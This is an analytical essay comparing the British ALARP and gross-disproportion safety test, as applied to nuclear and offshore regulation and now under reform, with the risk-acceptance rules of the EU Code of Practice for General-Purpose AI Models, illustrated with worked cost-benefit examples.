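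Supporters of the ALARP test can overstate how much it pushes employers to improve. HSE lists the idea that ALARP requires continually rising standards among the "fallacies" its staff should avoid. An employer has to do more when a better measure becomes affordable or when evidence shows that a hazard is worse than people thought. If the evidence shows that the hazard is less serious, HSE should allow the employer to relax its controls. HSE credits its wider philosophy of continual improvement for Britain's good safety record, but that record cannot show how much the ALARP test contributed.

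### Complaints about the test

The most common complaint from industry is that the test is vague. The companies the government consulted for *Ways of Working* found it hard to know when "enough evidence is enough", and said this sometimes led to excessive caution, extra cost and delay. The interim report of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent group the government appointed to review nuclear regulation, linked current interpretations of "reasonably practicable" to "a culture of risk aversion". Many of those the taskforce heard from wanted a fresh look at how companies and regulators interpret the term.

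HSE seems to accept that the test is vague, since it tells its own staff that there is "no simple formula" for what is ALARP. Good practice removes much of the uncertainty for ordinary workplaces. It helps least where the technology is new or the possible accident is very large, which is where an employer most needs a clear answer.

Another objection is that the calculation puts a price on human life. HSE replies that the figure measures what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If the average person would pay £10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, 100,000 people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. This is a fair answer to the charge that HSE would let a particular person die to save £1 million, but a weaker one when a company imposes the risk. Someone who would pay £10 to make their own life safer has not agreed that a nearby factory may endanger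 them whenever avoiding it would cost more than £10 per person. The disproportion factor partly meets this objection, since a factor of 10 requires the owner of HSE's plant to value each death prevented at more than £13 million.

An employer can also choose its assumptions to get the answer it wants. Suppose the plant's owner does not want to buy the £50,000 system, which costs about 5.4 times its expected benefit. A factor of 10 would require the purchase, but the owner could avoid it by using a factor of 3. Or it could keep the factor of 10 and persuade its analysts that an explosion is half as likely as they first thought. The ceiling on required spending would then fall to about £46,000, just below the system's price.

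HSE's checklist guards against both manoeuvres. The owner must justify its factor and show how the result changes under different assumptions. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. If the cost exceeds the ceiling by less than that margin, HSE will not find a refusal compelling unless the owner has already used the extreme value. In both versions of the example, the system costs less than twice the ceiling, so HSE should reject the argument. This protection depends on inspectors having the time and expertise to check the figures.

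Lawyers also disagree about whether the word "gross" belongs in the test. In *Baker v Quantum*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about workers' hearing loss, one judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", according to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. The 1974 Act requires only what is reasonably practicable. HSE nevertheless continued to use gross disproportion in its guidance.

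In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the final report of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, Fingleton (2025) took up the judge's criticism and recommended that the government change the test by secondary legislation to require what is proportionate to the level of risk. The plant's owner would then have a much better argument against paying £50,000 for a benefit worth £9,283, although "proportionate" is hardly more precise than "reasonably practicable". According to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future*, the Prime Minister accepted all the review's recommendations in principle and committed to implementing them within two years, which would mean by late 2027.

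## How nuclear and offshore regulators apply the test before operation

Most British employers decide for themselves what is reasonably practicable, and an inspector may not check their reasoning until years later, if at all. But the operator of a reactor or an offshore platform has to persuade a regulator before it starts operating. ONR controls reactors through a site licence, whose conditions let it stop work at many points. HSE controls offshore platforms mainly by accepting or refusing a safety case.

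### Two levels for each nuclear risk

ONR's inspectors judge nuclear safety cases using the *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which is guidance, not law. Most of the principles concern engineering and management, from the siting of a plant to the ageing of its reactor core. ONR has found that plants that follow good practice in these areas generally have risks that are at least tolerable. One chapter sets nine numerical targets, which apply HSE's three regions of risk (unacceptable, tolerable if ALARP, and broadly acceptable) to radiation.

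Each target has two levels. A new plant should at least meet the upper one, the Basic Safety Level, but the operator must still reduce the risk until it is ALARP. The lower one, the Basic Safety Objective, marks the start of the broadly acceptable region. Below it, the operator's legal duty continues, but inspectors need not seek further improvements and can just check the operator's arguments, because ONR thinks their time is better spent on higher risks.

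Three of the targets concern deaths from accidents:

| Target | What it measures | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Risk of death for a person on the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| 7 | Risk of death for a person off the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| 9 | Accidents that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10,000,000 a year |

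Target 9 includes cancer deaths in the UK up to 100 years after the accident. It is much stricter than HSE's limit for other major industrial sites, which is 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people.

Target 7 adds up the accidents that could happen anywhere on a site. For a single facility, inspectors usually work with Target 8, which allows small releases of radiation more often than large ones. It measures doses in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that reflects the harm radiation does to the body. ONR takes the chance of eventually dying from a dose as 5% for every 1,000 mSv, and for this calculation treats anything above 1,000 mSv as fatal. A facility that only just met the Basic Safety Level in every band would create these risks for a person who was always downwind:

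| Dose | Accidents allowed | Chance that the highest dose in the band is fatal | Risk of death a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 mSv | 1 a year | 1 in 20,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 1–10 mSv | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 2,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 10–100 mSv | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 200 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 100–1,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 20 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Over 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 years | Certain | 10 in 100,000 |
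| Total | | | 30 in 100,000 |

The total is three times the Basic Safety Level in Target 7. But the wind would carry most releases away from any one person, so ONR estimates that the risk just outside the site is about 2 in 100,000. This is below the Basic Safety Level and leaves a margin for the risk from other facilities on the same site.

An operator whose estimate narrowly fails to meet a level may refine its data until the estimate improves. ONR warns inspectors not to be drawn into arguments over such refinements, because a small change to an estimate does not make an unsafe plant safe. If a plant only just meets a target, inspectors should take a pessimistic view of the figures.

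Only two of the Basic Safety Levels are legal limits. They cap routine annual doses at 20 mSv for people who work with radiation and 1 mSv for members of the public. An older plant may exceed one of the other levels and keep running, but only if the operator can show that it has no practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. ONR also expects a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible, and its inspectors consider whether to shut the plant, so much depends on their judgement.

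### Licence conditions and hold points

ONR can attach any condition to a site licence that it considers necessary or desirable for safety. It uses a standard set of 36, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case, which must identify the plant's operating limits. Condition 15 requires the operator to review the case periodically.

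Other conditions let ONR divide a plant's construction and commissioning into stages separated by hold points, where the operator must stop until ONR gives formal consent. ONR might set hold points before the operator pours the first concrete for the reactor building, before fuel arrives, and before the first chain reaction. At each one, the operator submits the part of the safety case that covers the next stage, and inspectors examine a sample of it, concentrating on the greatest risks.

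A licence is therefore only the first step towards operation. ONR licensed the Sizewell C power station in Suffolk in 2024, years before any reactor there could start. ONR can also remove controls it no longer thinks useful. At the old Magnox reactor sites, it withdrew 98 "regulatory specifications", formal requirements it had imposed under licence conditions, and reported that this saved time and money for the operator and itself.

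Once a reactor is running, ONR can still direct the operator to shut it down, and the operator normally needs ONR's consent to restart it after a periodic shutdown for maintenance and inspection. At Hunterston B in Scotland, inspections in 2018 found more cracks than expected in the graphite bricks of one reactor's core. The reactor stayed shut until August 2020, when ONR accepted the operator's new safety case and let it run for a limited period. The EU Code has no comparable hold point, where a company must get a regulator's consent before it can proceed.

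### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

Before the Piper Alpha disaster, the Department of Energy regulated offshore safety through detailed rules and inspections, while also promoting oil production. Lord Cullen concluded that on the evening of 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked from the plate covering the gap, then exploded. The fire burst the pipelines that connected the platform to neighbouring platforms. Many of the crew had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for rescue and died there from breathing smoke.

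A government inspector had visited the platform weeks earlier, but Cullen found the inspection too superficial to test how the company managed safety. He wanted operators to work out how a major accident could happen and then show a regulator that they had dealt with the risks. He also recommended that HSE take over offshore safety regulation from the Department of Energy, which it did in 1991.

The 1992 regulations put Cullen's idea into law and gave existing installations until November 1995 to obtain an accepted safety case. The current regulations, from 2015, kept this system and extended it to environmental damage. They implemented an EU directive adopted after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

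The operator's safety case must analyse major accidents and show that the remaining risks are ALARP. It must also show that the operator's management system is adequate and that there are proper arrangements for auditing it. Independent specialists check that the equipment on which safety depends, such as fire pumps and shutdown valves, is suitable and in good repair. The operator must consult the workforce's safety representatives while it prepares the case.

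Because of the deaths in the accommodation block, every installation must have a temporary refuge, where people can shelter from fire, smoke and explosion while they find out what has happened and prepare to leave. The operator states how long the refuge will protect them and estimates how often an accident would make it fail sooner. HSE says in its guidance that this should not happen more than about once in 1,000 years. An operator whose estimate is close to that figure must give convincing reasons why it cannot practicably do better.

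Over 25 years, a platform at that limit would have about a 2.5% chance of losing its refuge. The limit is a hundred times higher than the Basic Safety Level for a nuclear accident with 100 or more deaths, even though a large platform may have more than 100 people on board. The two figures are not quite equivalent, because some or all of the people in a failed refuge may still escape. They also apply to different groups. Offshore workers are paid to be there and have a say through their safety representatives, whereas most of the people a nuclear accident might kill have no connection with the plant.

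When HSE accepts a safety case, it judges that the measures described should control the risks well enough to comply with the law if the operator carries them out. HSE does not certify that the installation is safe or that the crew will follow the procedures, and the operator remains responsible for both. HSE inspectors go offshore to check the platform against the safety case. The operator commits an offence if it departs from the procedures in its accepted case without a legal defence. It must review the case thoroughly at least every five years and obtain HSE's acceptance again before making a material change.

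### Who chose the numbers

The nuclear figures go back to the Sizewell B inquiry, which Sir Frank Layfield held between 1983 and 1985 to consider plans for a new reactor in Suffolk. Layfield thought that judgements about tolerable risk should be based on public opinion, but that the public had too little information to judge. In his 1987 report, he recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk for discussion. HSE did so in 1988 and revised the document in 1992 after inviting comments.

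The limit for large nuclear accidents came from another planning inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset. Its inspector, Michael Barnes, reported in 1990 that an accident causing a hundred to several hundred deaths should not happen more than once in 100,000 years. Regulators tried to express this as a limit on the release of two radioactive substances, but many sites had other materials that mattered more. In 2006, after commissioning research from the Health Protection Agency, they replaced the release limit with Target 9, which is based directly on the number of deaths.

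The Basic Safety Level in Target 5 comes from HSE's limit of tolerable risk for a worker, which is 1 in 1,000 a year from all sources. A worker who received the maximum legal dose of 20 mSv would have a risk of 8 in 10,000, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for accidents. The regulators halved that to 1 in 10,000 to allow for uncertainty.

The regulators based other figures on what the industry had achieved. Average doses to nuclear workers fell by more than two-thirds between 1992 and 2004, so the regulators lowered several of the Basic Safety Objectives in 2006, although estimates of the harm from radiation had not changed significantly. The objective for people who work with radiation went from 2 mSv a year to 1. That still corresponds to a risk of about 4 in 100,000 a year, which is 40 times HSE's broadly acceptable level. ONR considers that level unrealistic for this kind of work.

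ONR invited public comments on a draft of the 2014 nuclear principles, but says that it alone decides the final text. HSE consulted on the draft offshore regulations, as the 1974 Act requires, and gave the figure for the temporary refuge in its own guidance. In both industries, specialists at the regulator made the final choice, working from published reasoning and, for nuclear, two long public inquiries.

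### The Taskforce's criticism

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce published the most serious recent criticism of this system in November 2025. Its chair, the economist John Fingleton, wrote that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and that regulation was central to the decline. He also blamed indecisive governments and near-monopoly companies with little reason to control costs. The Taskforce called the sector's safety record excellent.

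Part of the criticism concerns good practice. ONR intends its principles as guidance for inspectors, but companies often treat them as requirements because that seems the easiest route to approval. Each new plant can then become the standard for the next, and expectations rise with no clear link to the risk. The 2006 cut in the dose objectives fits this description fairly well.

One of Fingleton's examples comes from ONR's assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design already in use abroad. The reactor's spent fuel pool was on an upper floor, as is standard for that type. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm limit on lifting at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the argument had taken a great deal of time and money.

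The other example is the expensive air filters that the developer added during the assessment. They reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 mSv, the filters would have lowered the annual risk of death by about 1 in 200 million for a person who would otherwise have received that full extra dose. Even if a million people had benefited equally, the filters would have prevented an average of one death every 200 years.

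This waste is hard to defend, but the ALARP test may not be the cause. The test does not require a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it reduces, and the filters look like a clear example. Fingleton's own explanation is that companies would rather pay for an unnecessary measure than argue with the regulator. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue for less demanding earthquake protection at a new building, it saved about £94 million and nine months. The Taskforce kept much of its supporting evidence confidential so that people would speak openly, which makes the case studies hard for outsiders to check.

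The Taskforce wanted companies to use cost-benefit analysis more often, because they now compare the costs and benefits of safety measures mostly in words, which makes it hard to resist an inspector's demands. It also recommended that ministers, rather than regulators, decide what risk is tolerable. Ministers would direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". Inspectors already stop pressing for further risk reduction at the Basic Safety Objective, but under the direction the operator could usually stop there too.

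Fingleton's proposal to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate might make less difference to small risks than to large ones. He says the nuclear industry already uses a disproportion factor of 10 at the Basic Safety Level but only 1 at the Basic Safety Objective, where costs are compared directly with benefits.

### The response from regulators and government

ONR has not publicly resisted the criticism. It began revising its principles in September 2025, two months before the final report (ONR, 2025). In its corporate plan for 2026/27, ONR (2026) promised to be "less risk-averse and more open to innovation". In June 2026 it issued new guidance intended to return safety cases to their original purpose as a practical tool for the operator (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026).

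Outside the regulator, the trade union Prospect titled its reply *Time to stop talking and start acting* (2025). The University of Manchester's Dalton Nuclear Institute pointed out in *A radical reset* (2026) that the government had accepted the recommendations but given little detail about how it would carry them out. Lawyers looked at the effect on other industries, since the 1974 Act covers almost every workplace. Nail (2025) warned in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that changing the gross disproportion test would have important consequences well beyond nuclear power.

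The UK government published its plans in *Building our nuclear nation* in March 2026. It had accepted every recommendation in principle, but it softened two. It will define "gross disproportion" in legislation for the nuclear industry instead of abolishing it, and has promised to maintain the present level of protection. It also asked an independent expert panel, due to report by June 2026, to define tolerable risk. The regulators are to apply the panel's advice "as appropriate", though ministers may take further action if they think the result falls short.

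Other changes would give ministers' aims more weight in ONR's decisions. The government plans to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security, and to create a commission that can settle disputes between regulators. A panel under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, oversees the reforms and reports to the Prime Minister's office. ONR's chief executive is a member, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural Nuclear Regulatory Reform Oversight Panel* (2026).

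The government's main numerical complaint was about the Basic Safety Objective for the public's routine exposure, 0.02 mSv a year. People in the UK receive an average of 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, and the government argued that such a low objective leads to safety upgrades with no health benefit. But it also kept the standard model of radiation risk, in which every dose does some harm in proportion to its size. Under that model, the upgrades have a very small health benefit, so the dispute is about whether that benefit is worth the cost.

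In July 2026, ONR (2026) put new draft principles out for consultation until 18 September. The draft renames the Basic Safety Objective the "regulatory focus level", to make clear that it guides inspectors' attention and is not a target for operators. It also raises several of the figures:

| Dose | Objective in 2014 | Proposed focus level |
|---|---|---|
| Routine yearly dose to staff who do not work with radiation | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
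| Routine yearly dose to a person off the site | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
| Dose on site from a fault the design must withstand | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| Dose off site from such a fault | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv |

ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) merges Targets 5 and 7 but keeps the same levels for deaths from accidents. Under the draft, inspectors "should not" seek improvements below the focus level, whereas the 2014 edition said only that they "need not". The operator's own duty under the 1974 Act has not changed.

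ONR justifies the new off-site figure by the doses found around nuclear sites and the limits of accurate measurement. At ONR's own conversion rate, 0.1 mSv a year corresponds to a risk of 5 in a million, five times the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. ONR would therefore stop pressing operators somewhat earlier than HSE's framework suggests. The figures may change again, because ONR was still waiting for the expert panel's findings when the consultation opened and planned to update its risk framework once it had them.

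## Whether an acceptable risk must still be reduced, and whether cost counts

The operator of a British reactor must keep reducing risk where reasonably practicable, even after ONR's inspectors have stopped asking for improvements. The EU Code's commitment on accepting risk has no equivalent rule. If a model's risks meet the company's acceptance criteria with the safety margin applied, the company may proceed, even if a cheap safeguard would reduce them further.

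The two tests also treat cost differently. If a risk is below the tolerability limit, a British operator may refuse a safety measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A signatory whose model fails the Code's criteria must reduce the risk or hold the model back, however expensive that is. The Code can therefore be stricter than ALARP about risks that fail its criteria, although it is laxer about those that pass.

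### After a risk has passed

The full assessment under Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a signatory to add safeguards only if it finds the risks unacceptable. A signatory could reasonably conclude that it may stop adding safeguards once it finds the risks acceptable.

Some of the Code's wording suggests that an acceptable risk must still be reduced. Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safeguards, which the glossary defines as ones "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating risk. If that purpose is to make the risk acceptable, nothing more is necessary once it is, but if the purpose is to mitigate risk, a further safeguard might still be necessary. The recital on interpretation favours this wider reading, because it refers to the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk without mentioning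 an acceptable level. But the drafters had deleted a promise to "further reduce systemic risk as appropriate" from the third draft, and it would be odd if the word "appropriate" alone still required that reduction.

A better argument for a continuing duty rests on the phrase "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. In another recital, signatories recognise that they will often need "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. Ruling out a risk is much harder than showing that it is acceptable. If this recital governed safeguards, a company would usually have to install the most advanced ones even on a model whose risks had already been judged acceptable.

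The measures themselves are less demanding. They require state-of-the-art methods for writing the Framework, evaluating models, and modelling and estimating risk, but safety safeguards need only be appropriate. A signatory therefore has to use state-of-the-art methods to measure risk, but not necessarily to reduce it.

The Code's recitals on precaution and proportionality add little on either question. Signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, but the only stated consequence is that companies should extrapolate from trends in adoption and research when they identify systemic risks. This may lengthen the list of risks, but it does not oblige a company to reduce any of them below its own limit. Proportionality mainly concerns how closely a company examines a risk and how much detail it reports. HSE similarly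 expects a fuller demonstration from more dangerous sites, but ALARP also involves comparing the cost of each safety measure with its benefit, which the Code does not.

The Code takes account of a company's resources only in its documentation requirements. Small and medium-sized signatories may give less detail in their Model Reports, but they must meet the same test of acceptable risk.

The duty to keep the Framework up to date probably comes closest to ALARP. A signatory must keep its Framework at least state of the art, and the Framework describes the safeguards required at each risk tier. If researchers develop a much better way to stop misuse, a company that still lists the old method may no longer have a state-of-the-art Framework. This pushes companies to keep up with the field, but it doesn't require them to look for every improvement worth its cost.

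The documentation requirements differ in the same way. In its Model Report, a signatory compares the model's risks with and without the safeguards it has implemented. An ALARP demonstration normally also lists the safeguards that were considered and rejected, but a Model Report does not have to. If the AI Office asks, a signatory must be able to justify its choice of a particular best practice, but the AI Office would first have to know which alternatives to ask about.

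### Good practice and best practice

The Code defines best practice as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk as the best way to assess and mitigate it. The regulated companies therefore set this standard themselves, while HSE decides what counts as "relevant good practice" under UK law. The EU standard may therefore not be the more demanding one, despite its name.

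There may be only 5 to 15 such providers, and the Code has no procedure for establishing what they accept as best practice. If one company adopts an expensive safeguard, its competitors have a reason not to accept it as best practice. They could instead call it state of the art, because Measure 5.1 allows state-of-the-art safeguards but does not require them. HSE also waits before applying a stricter standard generally, but the companies that would have to adopt the standard cannot block it because of its cost.

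Industry practice can also become less cautious. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, the legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) cite Google's announcement that year that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept. They say Google openly gave competition from OpenAI as the reason. They allow that Google may have been too cautious before, but object that a commercial motive is no basis for deciding how much risk the public should bear. If several large providers did the same, they could presumably lower the standard of best practice under the Code without anyone amending it.

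Nobody officially decides what counts as "state of the art" either. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found the phrase vague "to the point of being circular" in the Commission's draft request for AI standards. There it meant a developed stage of technical capability, which did not necessarily include experimental research. The Code's definition is more ambitious because it refers to the forefront of research, but this makes it harder to tell whether a particular company meets it.

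*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the discretion the AI Act gives providers, together with industry's part in setting standards, could weaken the constraints on AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight). The AI Office could reduce this discretion by publishing guidance on which safeguards it considers appropriate, roughly as HSE does when it recognises good practice.

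### The Commission's case against the UK

EU institutions argued about cost and safety long before the Code. A 1989 directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and one of its recitals said safety should not be subordinated to "purely economic considerations". During the negotiations, the UK and Ireland asked to add the words "reasonably practicable". The other governments refused, but the UK kept the phrase in its own law. According to ETUI-REHS's *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, an article from a European trade-union research institute, the Belgian delegation insisted that weighing costs against benefits was unacceptable.

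The Commission first complained formally in 1997 and sued in 2005. In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), it argued that employers should answer for any harm to their workers except in cases such as unforeseeable events beyond their control. It also objected that the British test took account of the cost of precautions. The UK replied that the directive required a safe workplace, not a risk-free one, and that its courts ignored an employer's financial position. CMS's *Health & Safety*, a law firm's note written before the judgment, warned that a UK defeat might also affect the use of ALARP in safety cases.

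The Commission lost, mainly because it had not explained its own position. It conceded that employers need not eliminate all risk, and that some risks are too small to need any precautions. The judges held that the directive did not require employers to be liable without fault. They also found that the Commission had not made clear what the duty to ensure safety involved apart from liability after an accident, so it had not proved that the British clause restricted that duty. The regulator, HSE, announced in *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) that the Court had "upheld" the phrase. This overstates the result, since the Court never decided that employers may weigh cost against safety.

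The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Mengozzi, did address that question. *Being Reasonable* (2020), a paper from the barristers at Old Square Chambers, quotes his view that the directive's test was whether it is "technically feasible to eliminate or reduce a risk". The British test can also excuse an employer who could have removed the risk. Mengozzi recommended dismissing the case for lack of proof. But as McDonald (2007) pointed out in *Being reasonable*, he also thought that a defence based on anything more than technical infeasibility was incompatible with the directive. An advocate general's opinion does not bind the Court, so the question remained open.

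ETUI-REHS objected that even asking whether a precaution costs too much "assumes that a price tag can be put on a human life". As an example of the consequences, it cited *Latimer*, a 1953 case about a factory floor slippery with oil. The employer did not have to keep the factory closed until the floor was safe, because the loss would have been too great compared with the risk of a fall. If the danger had been fire, the employer would have had to close it.

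British unions disagreed about how much the clause mattered. UNISON, a large public-sector union, wanted to abolish it because many employers used it as an excuse to do little or nothing. ETUI-REHS also quoted an official at Prospect, the inspectors' union, who said the wording had never limited inspectors' ability to act and was "a sufficiently tough standard". He blamed weak enforcement on a shortage of inspectors and on low fines, typically around £7,000. If he was right, hiring enough inspectors would have protected workers more than removing the clause.

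### Medical devices and offshore platforms

The Commission had more success with medical devices, whose manufacturers had to reduce risks "as far as possible". The international standard on managing these risks treated that phrase as similar to ALARP, so manufacturers could consider cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino write that the Commission objected in 2010. Under the revised European edition of 2012, manufacturers had to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations".

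The change created uncertainty about how far manufacturers had to reduce risk before they could sell a product, according to the industry group for the bodies that certify devices. In practice, certifiers came to accept state-of-the-art risk management as evidence that a company had reduced risk as far as possible. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Cost probably still influenced decisions, but outsiders would have found it harder to see how.

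The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices softened the rule slightly by requiring manufacturers to reduce risk only as far as they can without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. For example, they need not make an electrosurgical tool safer by reducing its power so far that it no longer works properly. This limit protects patients from losing a useful device, but it does not expressly let manufacturers refuse a precaution because of its price.

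EU lawmakers took nearly the opposite approach to oil and gas. *Directive 2013/30/EU on safety of offshore oil and gas operations* (2013) requires operators to manage the risks of major accidents so that those remaining are "acceptable". Article 2 defines an acceptable risk as one for which the time, cost or effort of further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate to the benefits of such reduction". Operators judging this must also consider the risk levels that best practice achieves. The EU adopted this test, which is essentially ALARP, six years after the Commission's lawsuit against the UK failed.

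Under this definition, an offshore risk is not acceptable while a worthwhile reduction remains available. If the Code had used the same definition, Measure 4.2 would have allowed a company to proceed only after reducing systemic risk as far as reasonably practicable. The Code instead leaves "acceptable" undefined. The offshore definition does not apply to AI, but it shows that a continuing duty to reduce risk is compatible with EU law and could be written in one sentence.

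### The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems

The AI Act itself contains a continuing duty to reduce risk, but it applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that affects access to jobs or education, and not to the models the Code covers. Under Article 9, providers of these systems must reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" through design and development, and must also judge the remaining risk acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

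Strangely, a company that sells software for sorting job applications will therefore have to reduce its risks as far as technically feasible, while a company whose model might help someone make a biological weapon can satisfy the Code by meeting criteria it set itself. Article 55 requires the second company to mitigate systemic risk. The AI Office could argue that this duty goes further than the Code, but Article 55 has no wording like Article 9's to support that argument.

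Whether cost counts under Article 9 is uncertain. The Commission had proposed the medical-device phrase, "as far as possible", and the European Parliament replaced it with "as far as technically feasible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the Parliament's phrase, partly because the Commission had no history of interpreting it literally. But Mengozzi had used almost the same words in 2007 to describe a test that excludes cost. A court might follow him, or might decide that a measure no company could afford is not feasible.

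### ALARP as a "third way"

While the EU institutions were still negotiating Article 9, Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested ALARP as a "third way" between the Commission's wording and the Parliament's. They argued that a company can always take one more measure, so if a rule sets no reasonable stopping point, companies will choose an arbitrary one. They thought it more honest to have companies weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the system's usefulness, as courts do in negligence cases.

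They recognised that commercial providers would tend to resolve doubts in favour of lower costs, but answered that the gross disproportion test already weights ALARP towards safety. They thought the approach of some regulators, who also demand a larger disproportion as the risk grows, suited AI because its harms are rare but very serious. They also argued that regulators and the people affected should help decide what is acceptable.

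Adding ALARP to the Code would have almost the opposite effect to adding it to Article 9, where it would have relaxed a duty that had no clear end. The Code already sets a point at which a company may stop reducing systemic risk, so ALARP would add a duty to continue where further reduction was worth the cost. The uncertainty that troubled device makers is therefore no reason to add ALARP to the Code. ALARP would even bring back a milder form of that uncertainty, since companies would again have to work out when they had done enough.

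The case for counting cost is also weaker for systemic risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that companies pass the cost of precautions on to the public, and that excessive precautions could keep useful systems from people who need them. A patient who faces a small risk from a diagnostic tool may also benefit from it. But with systemic risk, a company and its customers gain from a powerful model, while an attack it makes possible could kill people who have never used it, including people outside the EU.

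ALARP can partly address this separation. People living near a chemical plant may gain little from it, so UK regulators apply a stricter risk limit for the public and, in some cases, a higher disproportion factor. These protections matter because the company does not choose them. The *Edwards* test has no upper limit on risk, so a European version would need a limit set outside the company as well as a duty to reduce risk below it.

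Someone would also have to decide which costs count. An AI company might say that the main cost of a three-month release delay is permanently losing customers to a competitor. HSE's rules on lost production do not settle how to treat lost market share. If a regulator counted that loss in full, hardly any delay would be reasonably practicable for a leading company, and the public would in effect bear the risk to protect the company's market position.

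Lost usefulness is a better reason to leave out a safeguard. A filter that blocks every question about viruses would also obstruct vaccine research, which might benefit the same people an attack would endanger. The Code addresses this problem in a recital that encourages precise safeguards, such as ones that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value to medicine. But it does not say when a loss of usefulness would justify leaving out a safeguard.

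### Two safeguards under both tests

An invented example shows how much the results can differ. A company fears that its models could help someone carry out a biological attack that kills 100,000 people. It sets its limit at a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an attack a year. It applies a safety margin of a factor of two, so it accepts a model only if the assessed chance is no higher than 1 in 200,000 a year.

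For the ALARP test, the tolerability limit is also 1 in 100,000 a year, which is ONR's Basic Safety Level for accidents that kill 100 or more people. (A regulator might well want a stricter limit for an event this large.) The calculation uses HSE's 2003 value of £1,336,800 for preventing a death and a disproportion factor of 10. It leaves out injuries and economic damage. Each of the company's two models has one possible extra safeguard:

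| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed chance of the attack | 1 in 250,000 a year | 1 in 150,000 a year |
| Chance with the extra safeguard | 1 in 500,000 a year | 1 in 200,000 a year |
| Expected deaths prevented | 0.2 a year | 0.17 a year |
| Value of preventing them | £267,000 a year | £223,000 a year |
| Most the company might have to spend under ALARP | £2.67 million a year | £2.23 million a year |
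| Cost of the safeguard | £1 million a year | £20 million a year |
| Result under ALARP | Must add it | May refuse it |
| Result under the Code | May normally leave it out | Must add it or hold the model back |

Model A passes the company's test without the safeguard. Under ALARP, the company would still have to add it, because its £1 million cost is well below the ceiling. With a factor of 3, the ceiling would fall to about £800,000 and the company could refuse. If the safeguard cost £100,000, which is less than its expected benefit, ALARP would require it whatever the factor. The Code would still not clearly require it, unless it had become part of what counts as an appropriate safeguard.

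Model B's risk is below the company's limit, but not by the required safety margin. Under the Code, the company must spend £20 million a year on the safeguard or withhold the model, even though the safeguard costs about 90 times its expected benefit. Under ALARP, the company could release the model without the safeguard if it had already taken every cheaper measure that was reasonably practicable.

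Under the Code, the company could also revise its Framework to reduce the safety margin from 2 to 1.5, and Model B would then pass exactly. It would have to record the change and justify the smaller margin. A nuclear operator, by contrast, cannot change ONR's figure. Justifying the smaller margin honestly would be difficult, because the company would need to know its risk well enough to tell a chance of 1 in 150,000 from one of 1 in 200,000.

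## Whether AI risk can be measured well enough for limits and margins

Nobody can yet measure the risk from an AI model precisely enough to tell a yearly chance of 1 in 150,000 from one of 1 in 200,000, and the Code does not require such precision. Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, but they may express the estimate in words. Its examples range from a single label, such as "moderate" or "critical", to percentage bands paired with bands of damage in euros. A company could therefore find its model's risks acceptable without writing down a numerical probability.

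British regulators state their limits as numbers, and some researchers think public authorities should work towards doing the same for AI. Their case depends on how well anyone can estimate AI risks. The safety margin also depends on this, because a company can only set a sensible margin if it has some idea how wrong its risk assessment might be.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

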